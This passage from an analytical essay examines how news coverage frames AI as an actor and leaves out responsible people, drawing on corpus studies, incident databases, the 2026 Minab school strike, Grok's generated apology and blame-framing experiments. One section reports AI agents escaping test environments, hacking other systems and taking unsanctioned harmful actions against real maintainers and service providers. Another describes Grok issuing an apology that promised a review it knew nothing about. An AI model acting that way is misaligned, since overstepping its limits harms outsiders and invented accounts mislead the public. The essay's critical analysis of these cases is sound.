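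Before the launch, 3.2 per cent of the sentences met that test, compared with 2.3 per cent after it. The share fell partly because a fashion for stories about image generators had passed. Those stories, such as ones about what "AI thinks she'll look like at 50", supplied more than a fifth of the earlier qualifying sentences. The number of qualifying sentences still rose from 190 to 1,011, because the sites published more than six times as many articles about AI. General readers therefore saw the wording far more often, although it became slightly less common within AI news.

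The search matched "AI" and "the AI" but not "ChatGPT", so it would have missed some of the wording that critics complain about, such as "ChatGPT admitted". It was also hard to judge how human-like a phrase was. Two people who sorted samples of the sentences by type agreed on 65 per cent of those from before the launch and 59.5 per cent of those from after it. The one trained in computer science tended to see ordinary technical terms where the social scientist saw something stronger.

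Ryazanov and colleagues also published figures for roles that involve neither thought nor speech, which come closer to measuring agentive framing. Among the most common roles, AI appeared 2,709 times as an instrument that somebody used, and a combined 1,192 times as a helper, a creator or the agent of a deliberate act. These figures leave out rarer roles, and a sentence can treat AI as an instrument without naming its user ("AI is used to screen applicants"). But they suggest that news sites described AI as a tool at least as often as they described it as an actor.

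The balance is different for chatbots and the models behind them. In *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026) counted news sentences in which a large language model was the grammatical subject. They started with 18,032 articles about AI published by 15 outlets between 2022 and 2024, and kept the 1,631 that focused on large language models. Software found 2,188 such sentences, and coders then decided whether each one presented the model as an agent. A dictionary of mental terms helped to identify the sentences that also described the model as having a mind.

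Of the 1,631 articles, 45.5 per cent presented a model as an agent, but only 8.8 per cent (0.8 per cent of the original 18,032) described it as having something like thoughts. The study found none that attributed feelings to a model. Use of mental terms varied between outlets but not between regions. Some uses were hostile, such as calling chatbots "bullshitters".

Draisey (2026), in *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems*, reports that news articles pair "AI" or "ChatGPT" with human-like verbs less often than the researchers had expected from earlier research and opinion pieces. Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and two colleagues searched more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries for these terms next to verbs such as "learns", "means", "understands" and "needs", then read the pairs in context. Many of the pairs did not treat the software as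 a person.

Whether a phrase counts as anthropomorphic depends on the definition. Mackiewicz gives "AI needs" as a phrase that looks anthropomorphic but may not be. Bender and Inie say "AI systems need more and more power every year" hides the people who build and use the systems. Both readings are reasonable, because the sentence doesn't attribute a desire to software but does leave out the companies that decide to build larger data centres.

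The highest figure comes from Shardlow, Williams and colleagues, in *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language*. They annotated a year of research abstracts from a leading language technology conference, and news articles from the same period, for anthropomorphic descriptions of AI. They found at least one in 88 per cent of the news articles and 74 per cent of the abstracts.

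Part of the gap between 2 and 88 per cent comes from counting sentences in one case and articles in the other, since a single phrase is enough to count a whole article. But Ryazanov and colleagues found 1,011 qualifying sentences in roughly 5,050 articles published after ChatGPT's launch, so counting by article would raise their figure to at most about a fifth. The rest of the gap must come from a broader definition and a different choice of articles.

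Definitions of anthropomorphic wording about AI can be broad. *De-anthropomorphizing "AI"*, by Nanna Inie, Peter Zukerman and Emily Bender (First Monday, 2026), sorts such wording into eight categories. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Inie et al. (2026)*, lists them as thinking, the products of thinking, emotion, communication, agency, human roles such as "tutor", names and pronouns, and biological metaphors. A phrase counts if it fits any of them. "ChatGPT assisted students" falls under agency, and the suggested replacement is "the students used ChatGPT". "Speech recognition" and "prompt" also count, but replacing them with "automatic transcription" and "text input" would not tell readers more about who is responsible. The taxonomy is a guide to rewording, and Glessmer reports no frequencies from it.

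An earlier paper, *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (Inie, Bender and others, 2024), used four classes and acknowledged that they overlap. For example, saying that a computer "decides" describes it as both an agent and a thinker, so anyone who adds up the class totals would count that phrase twice.

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, used a language model instead of a word list. Their method hides the name of the technology in a sentence, and the model estimates which words would fit the gap. The score is above zero if words for a person ("he", "she") are more likely than words for a thing ("it"). In about 600,000 research abstracts and 13,000 news articles that cited the papers, the headlines scored higher than the research. Using a version of the same measure, *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (2025) found at least one sentence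 above zero in 34 per cent of abstracts in January 2023 and 40 per cent in December 2024.

AnthroScore measures how humanlike a sentence makes something seem, not whether the sentence presents it as the one acting. Cheng and colleagues give a score of 1.1 to a sentence about algorithms that "picked up on racial biases" and −5.5 to one that begins "Our approach delivers forecast improvements". In the second sentence, the approach is the grammatical subject and does the delivering, yet the score is about the least humanlike among their examples.

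News writers make a chatbot or its model the doer in nearly half of the articles that focus on such models, which supports the critics. The counts don't support the critics on thoughts and feelings, since writers seldom give AI thoughts and almost never give it feelings. The two news samples with known dates end in 2023 and 2024, so they provide little evidence about how journalists describe AI agents.

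### What a grammatical subject can show

Researchers can compare how often writers present AI as the doer in two newspapers, or in the same newspaper in two different years, by counting grammatical subjects with the same test each time.

Counting the sentences that have an AI as their subject doesn't show who was responsible, or even whether the writer named the responsible party. "ChatGPT gave him dangerous advice" may come directly before a sentence about OpenAI's testing. "His claim was denied" doesn't mention AI and would pass every test described above, but it names neither the insurer nor its software supplier. A text with few AI subjects can still leave out a lot of information about who was responsible.

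*Framing Generative AI* (2026) analysed whom the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal hold responsible for causing and solving ethical problems with generative AI. The newspapers placed responsibility at the level of society more often than with individuals. This analysis is closer to the question than a count of verbs, but "society" is a broad category, and a writer can hold it responsible without naming a company.

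### Laws, declarations and speeches

No systematic count of this kind seems to exist for policy texts, so the comparison below uses a few well-known ones and can't show how common either style is.

In the European Union's 2024 AI Act, the articles that impose duties typically begin by naming a role. Article 16 opens "Providers of high-risk AI systems shall", and Article 26 opens "Deployers of high-risk AI systems shall". Both providers and deployers must keep a system's logs, to the extent that the logs are under their control.

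The Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries and the EU signed at a summit in 2023, begins by claiming that AI "presents enormous global opportunities". Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that AI "will improve our healthcare", which leaves out the people who would have to make that happen. But the Bletchley Declaration also assigns a particularly strong responsibility for safety to "actors developing frontier AI capabilities". Wording that names only AI tends to appear where nobody is being asked to act.

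Counting grammatical subjects would be misleading even for the EU AI Act. Article 15 says "High-risk AI systems shall be designed and developed" so that they are accurate and robust, without naming who designs them. But Article 16 makes providers responsible for meeting that requirement.

Brookings argues that describing AI in human terms may also conflict with principles that governments already accept. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, emphasises accountability in its principles, and guidance from the US standards agency NIST calls for accurate descriptions of what a system can do.

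### Who appears in the incident records

Databases of AI incidents record the parties involved even when headlines don't name them. The AI Incident Database, a public archive modelled on aviation accident records, groups news reports about the same event and has separate fields for the developer, the deployer and those allegedly harmed. Its editors define the developer as whoever produced "either the parts or the whole" of the system, and the deployer as whoever is responsible for it in real-world use. The developer field therefore groups dataset curators, model developers and integrators under one label.

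Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents and 4,743 reports that the database held in March 2025. Both the developer and the deployer were known in 71.5 per cent of incidents, and in nearly 45 per cent they were the same organisation. The database's editors work mainly from published news, so in most cases a reader of the coverage could find at least one name for each role. Neither was known in 9.4 per cent of incidents, and about four-fifths of those involved deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), which people often post anonymously.

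The gaps are larger for people who never chose to use the system that harmed them, such as job applicants. The developer could not be identified in 32 per cent of those incidents.

These figures are not representative of AI harms, because the database depends on English-language media and a few prolific contributors. However, it links each report to the names of the parties, so researchers could count how many headlines contain either name. That would be a more direct measurement than any verb count, but apparently nobody has published such a count of headlines.

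The OECD's AI incident monitor collects news automatically and uses language models to classify and summarise it. The OECD defines an incident as an event in which "the development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads to harm. This definition is sensible for sorting news, but it uses nouns such as "use" for what people did, so a summary that follows it closely can link an injury to the use of an AI system without naming who used it.

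A company named in a report may still not explain itself. Since 2023, the AI Incident Database's editors have tagged reports that contain a response to an incident, defined as a public, official statement from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues read the 163 tagged reports, which concerned 48 incidents, and found that only five met the definition. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that had posted racist messages within a day of its release. Even these five contained little about what the company had learned or would change.

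Many of the other reports quoted companies' replies to a journalist or regulator, in which they often blamed somebody else in the chain. The publisher of Sports Illustrated, accused of running AI-generated articles under invented authors' names, said a supplier had assured it that people wrote the articles. After a program that predicts sepsis made far more errors in a hospital than advertised, a spokesperson for its developer said customers had been able to adapt it.

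Richards and colleagues conclude that a response is no more likely when the responsible party is known. Incidents in which one organisation was both developer and deployer made up 45 per cent of the database but 33 per cent of the incidents with a tagged response. For incidents in which neither party was known, the shares were 9.4 and 29 per cent. But many of the tagged "responses" came from people other than the developer or deployer, which weakens the comparison. After fake nude images of girls at a New Jersey school circulated, for example, the 21 tagged reports covered parents, the school, the police and legislators. The figures show that harms can provoke a strong public reaction even when nobody knows who caused them, but they can't show that anonymity makes the people responsible more forthcoming.

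The better-supported finding is that companies seldom gave a full account unless somebody had the power to demand one. In seven of the incidents with responses, the company that harmed users had both developed and deployed the system. Authorities held the company to account in three of these, in some cases under existing trading or data laws. In the other four, the response was mostly slight, such as a brief acknowledgement or temporarily switching off a feature. Richards and colleagues also found no response from a large technology company when another business had deployed its language model, though these companies sometimes responded when they ran the chatbot themselves.

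## What did "the AI did it" leave out in three recent cases?

To see what a particular headline left out, a reader has to compare it with what reporters and investigators found later. Counting verbs can't show this. The comparison is possible for three stories from 2026 whose early coverage made an AI the main actor: a missile strike on a school in Iran, a chatbot's apology for sexualised images of girls, and tests in which AI agents acted against people who had no part in the tests.

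### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, Iran. Most of the dead were children. A UN fact-finding mission later reported 157 deaths, several American outlets reported at least 175, and Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 adults killed.

Critics soon blamed AI for the bombing of the Iranian school. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, traces the suspicion to two earlier stories. Journalists had reported that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's language model, in the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, and Anthropic was in a public dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of the model. When Futurism asked the Pentagon whether AI had any role in the bombing, officials would neither confirm nor deny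 it. Donald Trump blamed Iran for the strike.

On 11 March, the New York Times reported the preliminary findings of a US military inquiry. According to Daily Sabah's *US probe finds American forces behind strike on Iranian elementary school* (2026), officers at Central Command, the headquarters directing the campaign, generated the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The school had once shared a compound with a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* describes satellite images that show a single compound in 2013, and a fence and a separate entrance for the school in 2016.

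Behind the question of whether "AI" chose the target stood at least five parties.

| Party | Its part in the campaign's targeting | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Intelligence Agency | Supplied the data that still coded the site as military | Why nobody corrected the entry |
| Central Command | Maintains the target list; its officers generated the coordinates | What its reviewers checked before the strike |
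| Political leaders and commanders | Ordered the campaign, set its pace and decided how many staff would work on preventing civilian deaths | Who approved this target |
| Palantir | Built the Maven Smart System, the software platform on which the military planned strikes | Whether Maven recommended the site |
| Anthropic | Supplied Claude, one of the models that Maven uses | Whether Claude processed anything about the site |

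The outdated entry is the best-established part of the story, but "human error" describes it only loosely, because at least one person had spotted the change and the problem went beyond one analyst's carelessness. The Decoder, citing a Los Angeles Times report, describes two central failures: colleagues missed a note an intelligence analyst had written about the site years earlier, and the military's computer systems did not exchange information. The New Arab cites a CNN report that analysts could not update all the old information before the strikes began. An official quoted by KEYT said the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

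Albergotti's headline blames "humans", a term about as broad as "AI", but his article specifies the thousands of people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs to build target lists. His sources are former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, and much of what they told him is about the usual procedure. The compound had probably been on a list that the US compiled over decades and that military lawyers could examine. Reviewers would have looked at the compound again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If they had seen anything odd, they would normally have asked for a computer comparison of old and new images, but nobody could tell him whether they did.

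Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school. This may be true of a system that somebody had set up to run such a search. But the military was already using Maven and the school was still hit, so it doesn't follow that the software it had would have helped.

The main dispute is over what Maven and Claude did. Albergotti writes that Claude scans and summarises documents for Maven, which can suggest targets and help rank them. The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) says Maven used Claude and other tools to generate the targets, while The Decoder reports that Claude itself suggested roughly 1,000 of them on the first day. Other reports give the same figure for the targets US forces struck that day, so some reports may have merged two facts. Bloomberg reported that Maven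 had recommended the school site, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Just Security reports that officials thought an AI-assisted targeting system was unlikely to have contributed, although the inquiry was still examining the possibility.

Bloomberg's report and the database finding could both be true. Maven could have recommended the site because its data already listed the site as military. In that case the software would have repeated an old mistake and perhaps given the site a higher priority, so blaming only the AI or only the database would be partly right. Only the inquiry's full report could confirm this. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April, but the Pentagon had not published them by late October.

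#### What an automated record made of it

The OECD's automated incident monitor has at least three entries on the strike. One of them, *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026), says in its summary that "a US military AI system, reportedly Claude, caused a fatal targeting error". But its explanation says "no direct harm or incident has occurred", and the monitor labels the event a hazard, its category for harm that could plausibly happen.

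The contradiction seems to arise because the software grouped different stories into one entry, then took the summary from one and the classification from another. According to the monitor's notes, only one of the entry's six articles reports the strike. The others concern Anthropic's policies, its quarrel with the Pentagon, or AI companies hiring weapons experts. The entry's explanation matches, word for word, the note on an article about Anthropic's court case.

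The articles date from 18 and 19 March, a week after the New York Times reported the database finding. The summary mentions outdated data and maps, but only as something the incident "highlights", and still presents the AI system as the cause. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Targeting by Project Maven Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran* (2026) names Maven instead of Claude and uses the weaker verb "contributed". A third entry, the OECD's *US Military Uses Palantir AI System in Iran War* (2026), does name the military in its title. The OECD warns readers not to treat any of these entries as its official view, but anyone counting AI incidents from the monitor could count this strike three times, with different software blamed.

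The AI Incident Database gave *Incident 1492* a clumsier but more careful title, in which a "Purportedly AI-Enabled Targeting System Was Reportedly Implicated". Its description begins with US forces reportedly striking the school, and covers the use of Maven and Claude in the wider campaign separately.

#### When "a human decided" protects the supplier

In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that "we don't know exactly how these models were used". He also said that the use had not broken Anthropic's policies, because "a human makes the final decision", a principle he thought the military had obeyed. The Next Web objects that he can't know whether anyone obeyed the principle if he doesn't know how the military used the model. The objection is mostly fair, though Amodei could have relied on what the Pentagon told him or on its standing rules. In that case he was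 repeating the customer's assurance. The military's use of Claude lay beyond Anthropic's accountability horizon.

Anthropic had also made relevant decisions. It refused to let the military use Claude in fully autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which Anthropic is fighting in court. But Anthropic accepted the use of Claude to help with targeting as long as a person approved each strike. Any question about the model can then be redirected to the person who approved. This is the moral crumple zone again, except that here the supplier assigns the person that role in advance, as a condition of sale.

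The argument also leaves open how good the human decision was. US forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't measure how long a reviewer had for each target, because many people work in parallel and lists of fixed sites exist long before a war, but the pace explains why critics doubt that the approval meant much. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group on AI risk, warned that approval could become a "rubber stamp". Jack Shanahan, a retired general and the founding director of Project Maven, the Pentagon programme the platform is named after, asked of a thousand targets, "are they the right targets?"

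Kevin Baker made a related argument in a Guardian essay that Longreads excerpted. He thinks that asking whether Claude picked the school hides a decision that people made years earlier, to shorten the "kill chain", the steps between detecting something and destroying it. From Lucy Suchman's 1987 book on plans, he takes the lesson that a formal procedure looks complete afterwards because it has filtered out whatever didn't fit its categories. The file on the school looked like every other file in the queue. The school was on Google Maps, but "Nobody searched", and Baker adds that at 1,000 decisions an hour nobody was going to. There were 1,000 strikes in the whole first day, so reviewers can't have worked at that rate on the targets that US forces actually hit, but his point about the queue doesn't depend on the number.

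Law professor Crootof's (2026) *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* focuses more on what the Pentagon had dismantled than on the software. Under President Biden, the Pentagon published a plan for reducing civilian harm in August 2022 and hired about 166 people to carry it out. Experts who studied more than 2,000 incidents had found that misidentification caused half of the incidents of civilian harm in Afghanistan, and a school mistaken for a base is that kind of error. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Pentagon then scrapped the policies and eliminated the posts. The Intercept (2026) reports that one of the bodies involved, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, shrank from 40 staff in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year, and that officials say its remaining staff may not investigate the Minab strike. Nobody has shown that a full staff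 would have caught the entry. But the debate about Claude left out these decisions, which identifiable officials made on known dates.

Crootof does think AI is relevant, because operators tend to defer to machines. In 1988, for example, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner that their combat system displayed as a fighter jet, killing 290 people. She adds that the government indemnifies military contractors against product liability. If she is right, a finding that the software was defective would cost the supplier little more than a finding of human error.

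She also quotes American officials describing such killings as a "tragic and regrettable accident" in 1988, a "tragic incident" in 2015 and a "tragic mistake" in 2021. Like "AI error", these phrases leave out the people who made the decisions, and official reports used similar wording long before language models existed.

AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) reports that in September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the US was behind the strike and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes. Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026) adds that the investigators thought US forces had acted recklessly. "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply, and the finding concerns a country's forces, not a named commander. It doesn't depend on what Maven recommended.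 The Philadelphia Inquirer's opinion article *AI error or not, Iran school bombing is a permanent stain* (2026) had blamed "U.S. humans" on 8 March, before any findings were public, regardless of what the software had done.

Some headlines still use the older wording. On 26 November, Newsweek published *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), an article about the failure to win the war. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI-supported systems had largely performed as programmed, and none of them described a betrayal. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that leaders had mistaken the speed and scale of strikes for military victory.

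### Grok's apology

In January 2026, news spread worldwide that people were using Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X, to produce sexualised images of women and underage girls without their consent. Several days later, large news outlets reported that somebody was finally acting. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) repeats examples of this coverage that Parker Molloy had gathered. Newsweek's headline was "Elon Musk's Grok Apologizes After Generating Sexual Image of Young Girls". CNBC reported that the bot "is fixing safeguard 'lapses'". The Guardian reported that xAI said it was working to improve its systems.

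xAI had issued no such statement. Reuters had asked its press office for comment and received the three words it sent in reply to almost any query, "legacy media lies". The reporters also saw a post from Grok's account on X, in the form of a letter signed "Sincerely, Grok". It expressed deep regret for an image of two young girls, described a failure in safeguards, and stated that xAI was reviewing the matter. Grok had generated the letter because a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology". Ball's explanation for the spread of the error is that Reuters first treated the letter as a statement, in both its story and its headline, and that other outlets adapted the story. Reuters later amended both.

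A language model cannot inspect its maker's safeguards or learn what the staff plan to do about them, so the letter's promise of a review was plausible text and no evidence that one was planned. A user who had asked for a defiant reply would probably have got one. Anyone planning to print the details that sounded like facts, such as the date of the image and the girls' estimated ages, needed to check them elsewhere first.

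Saying that Grok "apologizes" left out several people's decisions. Users requested the images. Staff at xAI decided what Grok would refuse to draw, and managers let it work inside a social network where the results could reach the public at once. The Guardian reported that Musk reposted, with laughing emojis, an AI-made picture of himself in a bikini while other people were using the tool on women who had not agreed to it. Another user asked for the apology, and editors decided to publish it. The women and girls in the pictures received nothing from anyone. Literary Hub's *Stop anthropomorphizing lines of code* says the writer Ketan Joshi collected headlines such as "Grok says" and argued that they removed responsibility from the people at X who had created the image generator.

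Joshi's criticism fits Newsweek's headline better than the Guardian's line. In terms of agentive framing, "xAI says" is the better wording because its subject is a responsible organisation, but it was also more misleading. A reader of "Grok Apologizes" might at least wonder how a program can be sorry, while the Guardian told readers that a company had admitted fault and started repairs. Naming the company instead of the AI helps only if the company did what the sentence describes.

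Ball attributes the mistake only partly to carelessness. The journalists, including some at his own publication, expected an official statement and saw one in the usual form, on an account that looked official. He quotes Molloy's remark that such framing is "a gift to tech companies" that would prefer not to answer for their products. xAI benefited in a fairly concrete way, because its real response was an insult, but for a while the public record showed an apology that committed nobody to anything. No evidence has emerged that the company planned this. The letter appeared to account for the failure but left out what had gone wrong with Grok's safeguards and who had approved them.

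Lawyers have quoted chatbots in a similar way. In a class action complaint accusing Google of copyright infringement, the publishers Hachette and Cengage stated that Google's model Gemini had "confirmed" that N. K. Jemisin's novel *The Fifth Season* was in its training material. Ball explains that, on the prevailing view, a model can't consult its training data, so Gemini's answer is no more informative about that data than a rival model's would be. The plaintiffs' lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that their case rests on long passages that Gemini reproduced word for word. Those passages are much better evidence, because they point to copying whether or not a model can report on its own training. Ball suspects that citing the "confession" may also be tactical, because Google might have to disclose more about its training to discredit it.

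### Agents "going rogue"

By August 2026, journalists and commentators were describing AI agents as "going rogue". *'Going rogue'* (Ahmed, 2026), a column for Fortune, discusses the phrase after a report by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release. The institute found that agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model took harmful or potentially harmful actions against real people and organisations outside its tests, and that OpenAI's Sol model also took "unsanctioned" actions. Both companies also disclosed incidents of their own, in which agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems, as Reuters noted in December.

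Ahmed argues that the phrase is convenient for the companies because human responsibility for what they build "dissipates" if the public believes that agents act autonomously. The phrase leaves out who built the model, who ran the test, who set the goal and who was harmed.

Anthropic and OpenAI built the models, and their training shaped what the agents could do and how readily they would do it. The institute ran the tests described in its own report, so somebody there was responsible for the boundary between the agents and the outside world. A program in a test can reach a real person only if somebody has connected it to the outside world or left a gap in the barrier. In the incidents the companies disclosed, the developer and the tester may have been the same firm, which would make the list of responsible parties even shorter.

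It is harder to tell where the goal came from. The institute wrote that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly "without specific prompting", which suggests that nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, said of "the Anthropic case" that the agents were "just doing exactly what human beings told them to do", though he may have meant a different incident. Both statements can be true of the same test if people set the goal and the agent found the means, a distinction that Reed and colleagues draw. Seth has a strong case for "exactly" if the testers set a goal and put no limits on how to reach it. If they told the agents to stay inside the test, he is wrong, and it may be apt to say that the agent did it.

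Calling the agent "rogue" prejudges this. A rogue employee breaks the employer's rules, so the word implies that the agent broke adequate rules. A report that "the testers gave the agent internet access and did not notice for some time what it was doing" would imply the opposite, and would be just as unfair without evidence. In the passages that Ahmed quotes, the institute describes what the agents did in plain verbs and some detail, but does not explain who decided what the agents could reach, or when its staff noticed.

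The people affected had the least to do with these decisions. They included service providers and the maintainers of an open-source software project, who had not volunteered for an experiment. In what the institute called the most serious case, one maintainer recognised that something was wrong and refused to approve the agent's contribution. So the last safeguard in a government safety test was an outsider who apparently did not know about it. A reader could easily miss the maintainer's role because "going rogue" directs attention to the agent's character.

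Ahmed's claim that the phrase is convenient for AI makers needs some qualification. A company that wants to sell agents to banks and hospitals has little reason to want the public to think they go rogue, and the incidents became public because the organisations involved reported them. The phrase might frighten customers and regulators more than it helps the makers. Ahmed offers no evidence about how readers reacted.

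He borrows the term "accountability laundering" from Kate Crawford, who researches AI at the University of Southern California. The term alludes to money laundering, where cash passes through so many accounts that nobody can trace its source. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona earlier in 2026, Crawford described a "shell game" in which people ask whether the designer, the deployer, the business client or the end user is responsible, and each can reply that nobody really knows yet.

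Of the three cases, Minab fits her description best. The model's supplier said it didn't know how the military had used the model, the military withheld its findings, and the public argued about software. But "laundering" implies intent, and a supplier's ignorance may be genuine. Grok fits poorly, since Musk's own companies made the chatbot and ran the network it worked in, and xAI didn't need to pass responsibility along because it could decline to answer. The agent tests involve no business client or end user. The institute and the two developers should have the instructions they gave and the records of what followed, whatever EU law turns out to require of such tests. Publishing both would show whether the agents disobeyed anyone.

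## Does the wording of a report change whom readers blame?

Early headlines about Minab, Grok and the agent tests left out people who had made important decisions. Readers may have blamed those people anyway, since anyone who reads that a chatbot apologised can work out that a company runs it. Researchers test whether wording matters by giving randomly chosen groups of readers the same story in different words and comparing their judgments. Most of these experiments concern fires, crashes and shootings, and the few about AI have produced conflicting results.

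### Accidents told with and without a doer

In *How much for a transitive?* (2010), the Stanford psychologists Fausey and Boroditsky gave 236 students one of two accounts of a restaurant fire. In the first, a diner called Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" and set the tablecloth alight. In the second, the candle toppled and the tablecloth ignited. Both accounts used the same nouns and verbs and described the same damage. On average, readers of the first account rated Mrs Smith's blame at 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7 and wanted her to pay $935 of the $1,500 damage. Readers of the second rated her blame at 4.01 and wanted her to pay $689. The gap in blame was about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely answers vary).

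Readers might have set a higher fine only because they blamed Mrs Smith more. To check this, Fausey and Boroditsky told 179 other students that an independent panel had already rated her blame as low, medium or high. The students took the rating into account, but those whose version presented her as the doer still fined her $153 more, a difference of 26 per cent.

A third experiment used an event that most of its 589 participants already knew about, the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Participants who read that he "tore part of the bodice" gave him 39 per cent of the blame, compared with 30 per cent among those who read that the bodice tore. The effect persisted even among those who also watched the video. The extra blame came mostly from "chance", whose share fell from 43 to 34 per cent, and the blame for Jackson did not change. Critics of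 AI headlines fear a different shift, from a company to a machine.

Outside the laboratory, it is hard to separate the effect of wording from the effect of the facts. Fausey and Boroditsky searched the records of nearly 200,000 trials at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Courts convicted in 77 per cent of cases whose records contained "burned it" and 57 per cent of those with "it burned". But people may have chosen "burned it" because the defendant was more clearly guilty.

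In *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect on perceived blame*, Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić (2022) repeated the first two experiments with a large sample of Americans and with Croatian students. The results held in English, but in Croatian the effect on blame was smaller and the wording did not change the fine. FORRT's online atlas of replications therefore lists the outcome as "mixed" in its entry *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*.

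Studies using other accidents have also had uneven results. In a student thesis from Zagreb, *The role of linguistic agentivity in the attribution of blame*, Posavec tested several other stories in Croatian and found that wording affected blame in only some of them. In *'he Ignited the Napkin' Versus 'the Napkin Ignited'*, Sudo, Durant and colleagues (2019) at the University of Florida found that similar changes in wording affected American students' judgments, as did the race of the person who caused the accident.

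### Crashes and police killings

News reports about cars, like those about AI, often name a machine where a reader would expect a person. Hannigan (2021), in *Research*, a Rutgers University news item, asks why people say that a car hit a person but never that a hammer did. The item describes an experiment in which Goddard, Ralph and colleagues (2019) gave 999 readers one of three versions of a crash report (*Does news coverage of traffic crashes affect perceived blame and preferred solutions?*). Wording that focused on the driver reduced blame for the pedestrian and increased blame for the driver. BikePGH's *From Victim-Blaming to Solutions* (2023), a tip sheet from a cycling group, reports that blame for the victim fell by 30 per cent.

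Von Schneidemesser and Caviola repeated the experiment with 1,537 people in Germany (*Language Matters*, 2025) and found a smaller effect. Their first version copied the usual style of German newspapers, with a headline about a pedestrian hit by a car. The second said that a driver had hit a pedestrian. Readers divided responsibility between the driver, the pedestrian and anything else. With the second version, the driver's share rose from 43.5 to 48.1 per cent, and the pedestrian's fell from 48.9 to 44.4 per cent, a relative drop of 9 per cent. Both shifts are about a fifth of a standard deviation. The American crash report had originally mentioned that the victim wore dark clothing. If the driver-focused version omitted this, some of the 30 per cent drop in the American experiment came from that omission.

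A third German version shifted responsibility much further, to 54.8 per cent for the driver and 33.2 per cent for the pedestrian. But it also added that the street had no crossing, that drivers there often broke the speed limit and that five pedestrians had died in the city that year, and it left out the claim that the driver had overlooked the man. The 11-point change in the pedestrian's share between the second and third versions is therefore mainly due to the different information. The change in wording moved that share by 4.5 points.

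The effect of passive sentences on blame seems to depend on whether they still say who did it. In *Officer-Involved*, Moreno-Medina, Ouss and colleagues (2025) gave 2,402 Americans a news story about a police killing with one of four opening sentences. Near the end of the survey, they asked participants to retell the story and coded half of the answers.

| Opening sentence | Retellings that said police shot or killed the man | Retellings in the active voice |
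|---|---|---|
| A police officer killed a 52-year-old man | 92% | 73% |
| A 52-year-old man was killed by a police officer | 91% | 59% |
| A 52-year-old man was killed in an officer-involved shooting | 90% | 46% |
| A 52-year-old man died in an officer-involved shooting | 76% | 38% |

The second opening, which is passive but names the officer, did not significantly change how readers judged him. The last two, which don't say who killed the man, together cut the share of readers who held the officer morally responsible by 9 percentage points, or 13 per cent, and reduced support for legal penalties by 8 per cent. Adding that the victim "was reportedly armed" also cut the share by 9 points, so leaving out the killer had about as much effect as adding a fact that many people would consider relevant.

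Readers of the third opening nearly always understood that the police had killed the man. Moreno-Medina and colleagues infer that this wording affected how readers responded to the information rather than what they learned. Readers also tended to copy the sentence structure when they retold the story.

These experiments give some support to critics of AI headlines, since leaving the responsible person out of an English sentence can modestly reduce blame for that person. But "officer-involved shooting" names no doer, while "the AI denied the claim" puts the AI in the insurer's place. Readers might blame the AI instead, or they might ask who runs it. We can't tell which from the size of the effect in crash and police stories.

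### Credit for a picture, blame for a cure

Ziv Epstein, Sydney Levine, David Rand and Iyad Rahwan published an early experiment on AI, *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?*, in 2020, after Christie's had sold an AI-generated portrait for $432,000. They described a program to readers as either a tool or an agent. Readers of the agent version held the artist who used the program less responsible for the picture and the technologist who developed it more responsible. In this case, human-like wording moved responsibility up the supply chain towards the developer, which is not what critics of such wording usually fear. However, people have strong ideas about what makes someone an artist, and may not reason the same way about an injury.

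*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* tests this question with a story about injury. The participants were 157 students from psychology and linguistics classes at the University of South Carolina, and the analysis covers the 122 who finished and could recall the story. Every student read about a language model called Dr. A.I., made by a company called Health A.I., and a dangerous home cure for the common cold. In the story, several people went to hospital, one died, and the families were preparing to sue the company.

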